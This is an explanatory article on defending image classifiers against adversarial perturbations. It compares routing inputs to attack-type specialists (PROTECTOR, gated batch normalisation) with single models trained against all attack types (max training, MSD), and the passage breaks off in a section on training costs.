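# Does Identifying the Attack Type Help Defend Against Adversarial Inputs?

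## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a machine-learning model misjudge it. Researchers have made such inputs for speech recognisers, malware detectors and language models, but most of the measurements concern image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Designers usually build a defence around one kind of alteration. A network hardened against faint noise across the whole picture may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, or tilts the picture. One response is to have the system first identify the kind of alteration, then apply a defence made for it. Researchers disagree about whether this first step helps.

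Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known adversarial image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For every pixel value, they computed whether a small increase or decrease would raise the error of GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Then they moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so a person sees no difference. The network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) recounts.

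Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect as many small changes adding up. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. Each change is too small to see, but the total grows with the number of pixels, which is large in a photograph.

### Three things called the attack type

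Strictly, the attack type is only the set of changes the attacker may make. "An ℓ∞ attack" names this set, "a PGD attack" names an algorithm for searching it, and "an attack at 8/255" gives its size, but papers use the three phrases as if they described the same kind of thing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, list the set, algorithm and size in separate columns of their experimental settings.

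Most such sets use an ℓp norm, which measures the size of a change v as ‖v‖p = (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p). For an image, each vᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

- **ℓ∞** is the largest single change. The attacker may touch every pixel, but none by more than the budget ε, and the result is a faint grain over the whole picture.
- **ℓ1** is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker has a total to spend and can spend it all on a handful of pixels, which then show up as bright or dark specks.
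- **ℓ2** is ordinary Euclidean distance. Squaring makes large single changes expensive and tiny ones cheap, so the attacker tends to spread the change, though less evenly than under ℓ∞.

These sets contain very different changes. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by 0.03 makes a change of about 92 in ℓ1 and 1.7 in ℓ2, far over both of those budgets. An ℓ1 attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, which is more than thirty times what the ℓ∞ budget allows for any one value. Training a network on one of these sets therefore leaves out much of what the others contain.

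Rotation doesn't fit the ℓp scheme. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width. A person still sees the same object, but the change can be huge in any ℓp norm because so many pixels change value. These attacks cut a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 3%.

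An attack's algorithm is separate from its set of allowed changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇L), where L is the network's loss, a measure of its error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one moves the image back to the nearest point inside the allowed set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the C&W attacks, which instead look for the smallest change that succeeds, balancing error against the size of the change. One algorithm can serve several sets. Kang and colleagues, for example, ran PGD on four of their five attack types, including one that warps the image like rubber. But Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient works badly for rotations, so they tried every combination on a grid, 775 per image.

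A component that separates FGSM images from PGD images may have learned patterns specific to an algorithm. For instance, FGSM moves nearly every value by exactly ε. An attacker can change such patterns without leaving the allowed set. Telling ℓ1 changes from ℓ∞ changes is a different task, and success at separating FGSM from PGD is weak evidence that a component can do it.

Budgets are hard to compare across attack types, since an ε of 12 in ℓ1 and an ε of 0.03 in ℓ∞ have no common unit. Kang and colleagues found that training against strong warping raised accuracy under strong warping and lowered it under every other attack type, a pattern that no single choice of ε would have revealed. Conventions for setting budgets also vary. *S2O* (2026) reports results at two settings, ℓ∞ at 2/255 with ℓ2 at 0.5, and ℓ∞ at 8/255 with ℓ2 at 1.5. Two papers that both defend against "ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞" may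 therefore have solved problems of quite different difficulty.

### How a defender hardens a model

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

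minimise over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true label and S for the set of allowed changes, while E averages over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change to each image that does the most damage, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep even that damage small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights using the results, and repeats. FGSM and PGD serve only to approximate the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, which was a good result at the time.

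Because S is part of the formula, the trainer has to choose it in advance, and a network trained on one attack type is a specialist in that type. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an ℓ∞ specialist on CIFAR-10 that classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each image. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, resistance to one type can rule out resistance to another.

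The damage need not be equal in both directions. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks and finds that training on ℓp noise helps against most "semantic" attacks, which alter things like colour or angle, while training on most semantic attacks hurts ℓp robustness. However, the experiment started from a network already made robust to ℓ∞ noise, so part of the harm may be the loss of that earlier robustness.

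One alternative is to train a generalist by putting several sets into the formula at once. Two other kinds of defence don't change the classifier's training. A detector checks only whether someone has attacked the input, usually so the system can reject it. Purification processes the input to remove a possible attack, for example by denoising, before the input goes to an ordinary classifier.

### How a tester attacks a defence

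A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has at most the network's answers to queries, and may have to attack a substitute network and hope that the examples transfer to the real one. An adaptive attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack to defeat all of it, including any recogniser. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and defeated them all, although the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests of their own. No single method would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

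One frequent reason for such failures is gradient masking. Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss to find changes that increase it, so a network can look robust merely because its gradient gives the attack no useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh in part.

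Tramèr and Boneh trained an ℓ∞ specialist on MNIST digits, in which most pixels are black. It learned to ignore any pixel value below ε, which works against ℓ∞ noise. An ℓ1 attacker can push a black pixel well past that threshold, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network appears safe. Attacks that use no gradients broke it. A recogniser that picks one specialist outright is a similar step function, so it may also appear safe only because gradient-based attacks fail on it.

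Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, including black-box attacks that beat white-box ones and attacks that still fail when the budget is unlimited. The absence of all five signs does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

The usual minimum standard is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed to need no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. They use different losses because the common one can flatten to zero when a network is very confident. The third, FAB, is another white-box attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries. Croce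 and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

AutoAttack's creators present it as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. That caveat is relevant to a system with a recogniser, because none of the attacks in AutoAttack is designed to exploit a wrong guess about the attack type. A good AutoAttack score is therefore necessary but far from sufficient to show that such a system is robust.

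### Average accuracy and union accuracy

A tester can score a model against several attack types in two ways. R(f; S) is the error rate of model f when the attacker picks the worst change in S for each input. For types S₁ to Sₙ, the average error is the mean of the R(f; Sᵢ). The worst-case error is R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ), where the attacker may use any type on any input and the model must withstand them all. Subtracting each error from one gives average accuracy and union accuracy. An example with five made-up inputs shows how the two can differ.

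| Input | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack | Under whichever is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The average accuracy is 70% and the union accuracy is 40%. If the one ℓ∞ failure had fallen on input 2 instead of input 4, the average would still be 70%, but the union accuracy would rise to 60%. That is the highest it could be here, because union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under a single type. The gap between the two scores depends on whether the failures fall on the same inputs. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments they mostly did, and their best CIFAR-10 generalist for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 reached 64.1% on average and 61.1% on the union.

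Average accuracy is a suitable measure when attack types occur at random. But an attacker who wants a wrong answer will use whatever works, so Tramèr and Boneh regard the union as the more natural measure for security, which seems right. The meaning of "union" needs checking in each paper, though, because *Generalist++* (2025) calls the plain average of two AutoAttack scores "union robustness".

### Three defenders

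Suppose a defender has a good specialist for every attack type. The value of identifying the attack then depends on how three defenders compare against the same attacker. The first has an oracle, a hypothetical source that always gives the true attack type, and uses the matching specialist. The second must infer the type from the input alone. The third ignores the type and uses a generalist or purification on every input.

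The difference between the first two defenders has come up before in a narrower form. Batch normalisation is a standard network layer that rescales signals using averages collected during training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) showed that clean and attacked images produce quite different averages, and that keeping a separate set for each makes training more robust. But the defender must then choose a set for each new image. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that no oracle is available to make that choice, and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) raises the same objection to the methods that followed. Liu and colleagues addressed this by building the second defender, a network that keeps separate averages for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ inputs and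 uses a small added subnetwork to guess which ones apply.

A gain for the first defender need not carry over to the second, and the reason shows up in the attacker's objective. Write fᵢ for the specialist in type i, and g for the recogniser, which maps an input to a guessed type. Against the oracle, an attacker limited to the set Sᵢ has to solve

max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L( fᵢ(x + δ), y ).

The specialist is fixed, and it trained on exactly this problem. Against the recogniser the problem becomes

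max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L( fⱼ(x + δ), y ), where j = g(x + δ).

The choice of specialist depends on δ, which the attacker controls. If a change leads the recogniser to choose the wrong specialist, the image goes to a network that was never trained on that attack. The recogniser's accuracy on ordinary attacked images is a poor measure of this risk, because nobody made those images to mislead the recogniser.

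Tramèr and Boneh remark, for example, that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black pixels where the picture no longer fills the frame. A simple rule could send those images to a rotation specialist and the rest to an ℓ∞ specialist, and it would achieve the best possible average accuracy. They don't claim that it would achieve the best union accuracy, because the attacker can still choose, for each image, an attack type whose specialist fails. The rule relies on the gap being filled with black, but Engstrom and colleagues also show adversarial rotations that fill it with a reflection of the image. The rule would send those to the ℓ∞ specialist, whose accuracy under Tramèr and Boneh's rotation attacks was about 9%.

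The attacker loses nothing by that evasion. Under an ℓp budget, it might weaken the attack considerably, because the same small change has to cause errors in both the recogniser and the specialist it then selects. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) bases its defence on this trade-off. The third defender has no recogniser to attack, but gives up any benefit the specialists would have provided.

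## The case for recognising the attack and sending the input to a specialist

Sending inputs to specialists requires a recogniser, which can make mistakes, so the specialists have to be good enough to make up for them. Supporters of the design think they are, arguing that a network hardened against one attack type withstands that type better than a generalist does. They also argue that the recogniser can tell the types apart because they leave different traces in an image, and that an attacker who misleads it must also fool the specialist with the same small change.

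Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) devised multi steepest descent (MSD) and used it to train a generalist that beat earlier ones on CIFAR-10. In 2022, Maini and colleagues proposed PROTECTOR, which replaces the single model with a recogniser and a set of specialists, because generalists were still significantly less robust than networks trained against a single attack type.

### Why supporters expect specialists to win

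A generalist has to resist several attack types with one set of weights. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the usual result as a poor compromise, with the network highly robust to some types but weak against others, and results that vary a lot between datasets. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) adds that this kind of training has limited flexibility in which types it covers. A defender with separate specialists could cover a new type by training one more specialist and teaching the recogniser one more category, while a generalist would need retraining on all the types, old and new.

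The attack types leave different traces because an ℓ1 budget favours a few large changes, while an ℓ∞ budget favours many small ones. Maini and colleagues prove for a toy task that the types form different distributions, and Liu and colleagues found that each type shifts the signals inside a network differently.

The most important claim is that disguising an attack's type weakens it, because the feature that identifies the attack also makes it strong. This answers the objection that a recogniser is one more model to fool. Suppose an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 wants the recogniser to mistake a change to a CIFAR-10 image for ℓ∞ noise. The obvious disguise is to spread the change evenly over the image's 3,072 values, but each value then moves by only about 0.004. That is roughly an eighth of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, and the ℓ∞ specialist has trained against much larger changes. An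 ℓ∞ attacker could imitate an ℓ1 attack by changing only a dozen values, but each can move by at most 0.03, so the total change is at most 0.36, compared with 92 when all the values move by that much.

A disguise does no special harm if the change also fits the budget of the type it imitates, since the specialist in that type was trained on such changes. The attacker needs a change that the recogniser assigns to one type but that exceeds that type's budget. An ℓ∞ change with a total size of 92 would work if some small adjustment made the recogniser classify it as ℓ1. Maini and colleagues derive the attacker's trade-off theoretically and conclude that strong attacks on the whole system are difficult. However, the recogniser is normally a neural network too, and its answer can change for reasons that have little to do with how the input looks, so the attacker may have better options than the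 simple disguises above.

### How accurate the recogniser has to be

A short calculation shows how many wrong guesses a routed system can afford. Suppose the attacker uses a single type on every input. Let a be the accuracy of the specialist in that type, b the accuracy of the specialist that receives an input after a wrong guess, and g the accuracy of a generalist on the same attacks. Let r be the share of inputs whose type the recogniser gets right. The routed system's accuracy is then

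r·a + (1 − r)·b

and it matches or beats the generalist when

r ≥ (g − b) / (a − b).

If a is 60%, b is 20% and g is 45%, the recogniser has to be right on 25/40, or 62.5%, of the inputs. Guessing randomly among three types would be right 33% of the time, so this looks like a modest requirement.

The system can guess wrong on up to (a − g)/(a − b) of inputs before it does worse than the generalist, which is 37.5% in the example. The numerator is the specialist's lead over the generalist, and the denominator is the accuracy lost when an input goes to the wrong specialist. If the generalist improves from 45% to 55%, the limit falls to 12.5%, and at 60% it falls to zero. A lower b also reduces the limit. With b at zero, the recogniser in the original example would have to be right at least 75% of the time. Such low values are plausible, since Kang and colleagues found that training against one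 attack type sometimes reduces robustness against another.

The formula assumes that the recogniser is equally likely to misroute any image, whether or not a specialist would classify it correctly. With the same percentages and 200 attacked images, the right specialist would classify 120 correctly and the wrong one 40, and a recogniser at the break-even point would misroute 75. For the same recogniser accuracy, the system's accuracy depends on which 75 images are misrouted. Under independence, the system gets 90 right, or 45%. If all 75 are images that only the right specialist could have classified correctly, it gets 45 right, or 22.5%. If all 75 are images that the right specialist would have missed, and they include all 40 that the wrong one gets right, it gets 160 right, or 80%.

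An attacker who knows the system will push towards the low end of that range. But Maini and colleagues claim, in terms of the formula, that an attacker who lowers r has to accept a higher b, because a change that misleads the recogniser has less room left to mislead the specialist. Measurements of r and b on ordinary attacks can't show which effect is larger.

The calculation also covers one attack type at a time, so combining its results across types gives average accuracy, not the union accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh prefer for security. A routed system can match a generalist on every attack type and still have clearly lower union accuracy. Suppose both score 45% on ℓ1 attacks and 45% on ℓ∞ attacks. If the generalist fails on the same images both times, its union accuracy is also 45%. The routed system uses a different network for each type, and its recogniser makes different mistakes on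 each, so its failures are more likely to fall on different images. If those failures were independent, its union accuracy would be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. In practice some images are hard for every network, so the loss would probably be smaller.

### PROTECTOR

PROTECTOR, published in 2022, is an early statement of the idea and follows the argument closely. It labels an image in three steps:

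1. A perturbation classifier, which is this system's recogniser, examines the input and predicts the attack type.
2. The system selects the image classifier that its designers trained against that type.
3. The selected classifier labels the image.

Suppose an attacker adds ℓ1 specks to a photograph of a frog. If the perturbation classifier predicts ℓ1, the image goes to a network trained on many specked frogs. If it predicts ℓ∞, the image goes to a network trained only on images with faint grain, and no other network can correct the answer.

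Because the specialists are separate networks, the defender can use ordinary adversarial training to train each one against a single attack type, without giving up robustness to that type to handle the others. However, the defender has to train and store a full network for every type, plus the recogniser.

Maini and colleagues tested PROTECTOR on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and report that it beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5%. This union score is more meaningful than each specialist's score on its own attack type, because it also reflects the recogniser's mistakes. How much it proves depends on how much effort went into designing test attacks that cause such mistakes.

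They also report large gains on a wider set of attacks that adds recolouring and spatial changes such as rotations. The argument for specialists should be strongest there. A rotation and faint noise have little in common, so a single network has less to gain from training on both, and a recogniser should be able to tell them apart more easily than ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise.

### Gated batch normalisation

Liu and colleagues had published another version of the idea in 2020, and two of its authors, Xinyun Chen and Dawn Song, later worked on PROTECTOR as well. Their system, gated batch normalisation, puts the choice of specialist inside one network. It builds on the batch normalisation layer, which rescales each signal x as

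x̂ = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ξ) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the signal's mean and variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ξ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On new images, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² from training. Because μ and σ² differ between attack types, a single set of averages may fit none of the types well.

Liu and colleagues split each such layer into four branches, which hold separate averages for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ inputs. Each specialist is only a set of these averages, and all four share the network's other layers, which hold most of what it has learned about recognising objects.

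Each batch normalisation layer has its own gate, a small subnetwork that serves as recogniser. A network called ResNet-20, which they used for their main CIFAR-10 tests, has 19 gates. Each gate looks at the signals entering its layer and produces four weights that add up to one. The layer computes all four normalised versions of the signals and adds them together in those proportions:

x̂ = g₀x̂⁰ + g₁x̂¹ + g₂x̂² + g₃x̂³

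If a gate gives a weight of 0.7 to ℓ∞ and 0.1 to each of the others, 70% of the output comes from the ℓ∞ branch. A wrong or uncertain guess produces a poor mixture at one layer, but later gates can still produce a better one. Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which each gate picks only the branch with the largest weight. Its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the mixture's under every attack they compared, so blending the branches seems to add little.

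Training uses two losses. In each round, the trainer takes a batch of clean images and runs PGD three times to make an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ version of it. Each of the four batches passes through its own branch and updates that branch's averages. The domain prediction loss then trains the gates:

L_DP = sum over types k and inputs x of ℓ( gate(x), k )

The classification loss trains the rest of the network:

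L_cls = sum over types k and inputs x of ℓ( f(x; branch k), y )

In both, ℓ(·,·) is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer. The right answer is the attack type k for the gates and the object label y for the rest of the network.

The trainer made the attacks and so knows the type of every training input. The classification loss always uses the correct branch, which means the gates don't affect how the rest of the network learns. After training, the network has to rely on the gates to identify the attack, but its shared layers were never trained on inputs that a gate had sent to the wrong branch.

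The system is also slower to train and run than a generalist. Training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 31.1 hours, against 7.7 hours for MSD and 20.4 for a generalist trained on every attack type for each image. Classifying 10,000 images took 2.0 seconds instead of about 0.6.

### What gated batch normalisation achieved

For each attack type, Liu and colleagues ran several attack algorithms and reported the worst result. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its "All attacks" column gives union accuracy. AVG and MAX are generalists trained with Tramèr and Boneh's two methods. AVG was trained on all the attacked versions of each image, and MAX only on the most damaging one.

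| Model | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 specialist | 22.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.3% |
| ℓ2 specialist | 34.2% | 51.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% | 87.9% |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% | 84.2% |
| AVG | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 80.6% |
| MAX | 33.3% | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.9% | 77.0% |
| MSD | 43.7% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 79.1% |
| Gated batch normalisation | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 80.7% |

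Gated batch normalisation classified 48.7% of images correctly against all attacks, 10.8 percentage points more than MSD, the best generalist in the comparison. The extra robustness did not lower accuracy on clean images, which was 80.7%, about the same as AVG's and slightly above MSD's.

The size of the lead depends partly on which figure is used for MSD. Liu and colleagues measured 37.9% for the version they trained, but Maini, Wong and Kolter reported 47.0% for their own MSD network on the union of the same three types, with the same budgets. Measured against that original figure, the lead is under two points. Differences in the networks and test attacks may explain the gap between the two figures. Network size alone probably doesn't, because MSD reached only 40.0% when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger network. In the abstract of the first version of their paper,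 Liu and colleagues put the advantage over earlier defences at 10–20%, but in a later version they mention only "large margins".

Liu and colleagues also tested a network with two branches, one for clean images and one for attacked images of every type, and a gate to choose between them. Its accuracy was 20.7% against all attacks. Most of the shortfall comes from one algorithm, the ℓ2 version of the C&W attack, which cut accuracy to 20.8%. Under PGD with the same ℓ2 budget, the two-branch network reached 60.5%, against 69.5% for the four-branch network. The benefit of identifying the attack type, rather than merely detecting an attack, is therefore somewhere between moderate and very large, depending on which attack one takes as the better measure.

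The results are more striking on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Gated batch normalisation reached 38.9% accuracy against the union of all attacks, while no generalist exceeded 5.0%. Its accuracy on clean images was 43.4%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because accuracy against the union should not exceed accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone, which was 38.7%.

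### A gain that routing does not explain

Routing to specialists can't account for these results. The specialists in the table beat the best generalist only on ℓ∞ attacks, where the ℓ∞ specialist scored 42.1% and MSD 38.0%. If wrong guesses send inputs to the ℓ2 specialist, which scored 19.3%, the break-even formula gives

(38.0 − 19.3) / (42.1 − 19.3) = 82%.

If they go to the ℓ1 specialist, which scored zero, the requirement rises to 90%. On ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, even a perfect recogniser would not make routing among these three specialists better than using MSD, because MSD beats the matching specialist.

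Gated batch normalisation scored 49.9% on ℓ∞ attacks, almost eight points more than the ℓ∞ specialist. Picking the right specialist cannot by itself explain this gain, because even with a perfect recogniser the score should be roughly limited to the specialist's own. Under the independence assumption, accuracy is r·a + (1 − r)·b, where r is how often the recogniser picks the right specialist, a is that specialist's accuracy, and b is the accuracy when it picks the wrong one. This can never exceed a as long as b is lower.

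The specialists may have been weak. The ℓ1 specialist did worse on ℓ1 attacks than the ℓ2 specialist did, despite being trained to resist them. It kept 70.3% accuracy under PGD, the algorithm used in its training, but only 22.4% under the Brendel and Bethge attack, which searches for ℓ1 changes differently. It seems to have learned to resist PGD more than ℓ1 attacks in general. Better specialists would raise a and make the case for routing look stronger than it does in this table.

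Sharing layers may also have helped. The shared layers train on clean images and all three kinds of attacked image, while the separate averages keep the types from interfering with one another. Liu and colleagues say they want the shared layers to learn features that stay the same whatever the attack. On that reading, their system is closer to a generalist that first adjusts its signals to the attack than to a collection of specialists. Its success would be evidence that recognising the type is useful, but not that the defender needs a separate specialist for each type.

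The gates may also have made the test attacks weaker. FGSM takes only one step, so it should normally do less damage than attacks that take many steps with the same budget. It did less damage to the ℓ∞ specialist, which kept 54.3% accuracy under FGSM, 50.8% under a ten-step version and 44.7% under PGD with 1,000 steps. But FGSM did the most damage to gated batch normalisation, which kept 56.0% under FGSM, 72.9% under the ten-step version and 58.1% under PGD. The same reversal appears in the two other network designs that Liu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. Gradient masking can produce this pattern. The 49.9% figure already takes account of AutoAttack, which was stronger than any of these attacks, but Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack only for ℓ∞. They also ran attacks aimed at the gates and concluded that masking was not the reason for the robustness.

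### Newer versions of the idea

Some later systems route inputs without identifying the attack type. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025), for example, defends networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. Its experts' predictions tend to differ more on nodes that an attacker has tampered with, and training pushes the router towards experts whose predictions differ from the rest on those nodes.

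For images, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, repeat the original argument that a single set of weights forces an unfavourable compromise between attack types. They prefer choosing one expert to combining the answers of several because, under an ℓ1 attack for example, the ℓ1 expert may be right while the others are wrong, and combining their answers could override the correct one. Their system scored 18.23% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, against 15.86% for the better of two earlier defences. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it scored 39.65% against 37.52%.

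Zhang and Wang use less specialised experts than PROTECTOR does. They start with one network trained against ℓ1 attacks and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and train a continuous series of networks between them. From this series they choose experts that do well on a particular attack type and whose accuracy on their worst type is close to the best available. They avoid narrower experts because an attacker could get an ℓ∞ attack sent to an ℓ1 expert, and a narrow one would fail badly.

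Suppose that less specialised experts score 55% on their own type instead of 60%, and 40% on the wrong type instead of 20%. To break even with a generalist that scores 45%, the recogniser then has to be right only a third of the time instead of 62.5%. The more specialised experts do better only if the recogniser is right more than 80% of the time. A defender who expects attackers to mislead the recogniser should therefore prefer experts that are closer to generalists, even though this gives up some of the advantage of having specialists.

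## The case for one model trained against all attacks at once

Supporters of a single model argue that a defender should train directly for union accuracy because the attacker chooses the attack type. In the standard formula for adversarial training, this only means replacing the single set S with the union of the sets for every type. This produces one ordinary network, with no recogniser to fool. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, consider the main weakness of ensembles and preprocessing defences to be that they depend on guessing the attack correctly. Tramèr and Boneh point out that two classifiers, each robust to one attack type, may form an ensemble that is robust to neither.

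*Auto-ART* (2026) gives further evidence that training against one attack type isn't enough. It covers ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their accuracy against the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below their accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone.

### Average and max training

AVG and MAX in the earlier results table are Tramèr and Boneh's two methods, average training and max training. Average training uses a version of each image for every attack type, while max training uses only the version with the highest loss. If the three versions of an image have losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, average training weights all three equally, and max training uses only the third.

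Max training directly targets union accuracy, provided that the attacks come close to finding the worst change. Average training can leave a model weaker against one attack type in exchange for gains against the others. Their best CIFAR-10 generalist came from max training and reached 61.1% on the union, compared with 59.4% for average training. The budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1.

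Both methods need strong, fast attacks. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes only one pixel value per step, which is too slow for training, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes many of the most sensitive values at once.

Even so, both methods did badly on MNIST digits with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Like the ℓ∞ specialist, the networks masked their gradients, this time against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training. Max training trains on whichever attack seems to do the most damage, so it can't correct a weakness that its own attacks can't find. Attacks that need no gradients cut the max-trained network's union accuracy to about 52%.

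### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that max training runs each attack separately, so no attack can use the room that the other budgets allow. MSD builds a single attack, and reconsiders the type at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current changed image.
2. For each attack type, take one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm, then move the result back inside that type's budget if necessary.
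3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

Suppose an image has three pixel values and the gradient is (6, 3, 2), which means that raising the first value by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the loss. Let the budgets be 0.1 for ℓ∞, 0.12 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for ℓ1, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. Starting from the unchanged image, the candidates are:

| Type | Candidate change | Rise in loss |
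|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.55 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.49 |
| ℓ1 | (0.10, 0, 0) | 0.60 |

All three candidates fit their budgets, and MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate. In a real image, the ℓ1 step spreads over 5 to 20 values, chosen the same way.

The example also shows how MSD can miss a stronger attack. If the gradient stays the same, the second ℓ1 step leads to (0.20, 0, 0), which exceeds the budget and shrinks to (0.15, 0, 0), for a total rise of 0.90. The ℓ∞ candidate, (0.10, 0.05, 0.05), reaches 0.85, so MSD keeps the ℓ1 change, and no later step improves on it. A separate ℓ∞ attack would have reached (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and a rise of 1.10. MSD would have found that attack too if the ℓ1 step had been 0.05 instead of 0.1, because it would have selected ℓ∞ from the start. Step sizes therefore influence which type MSD trains against, and Maini, Wong and Kolter adjust them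 to correct a network's bias towards one type.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, MSD reached 47.0% accuracy against the union of the three attacks, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for max training. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% and max training 42.1%. MSD was also easier to tune than max training. About 40% of the MNIST settings tried gave MSD more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% gave max training more than 40%.

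MSD's advantage over max training disappeared in a later test. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, with every method and nearly the same budgets. Max training reached 44.0% on the union, MSD 43.9% and average training 40.1%. Max training's poor result in the earlier comparison probably came more from tuning or the training attacks than from the method itself. MSD still takes less compute, because all three candidates at a step share one gradient. Zhang and Wang, on the other side of the debate, use MSD attacks to train the series of networks from which they pick their experts.

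### Cheaper training and later methods

In Croce and Hein's tests, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 151 seconds for an ℓ∞ specialist, 306 for MSD and 466 for max training. Training on one randomly chosen attack type per batch took 161 seconds, but reached only 40.4% on the union.

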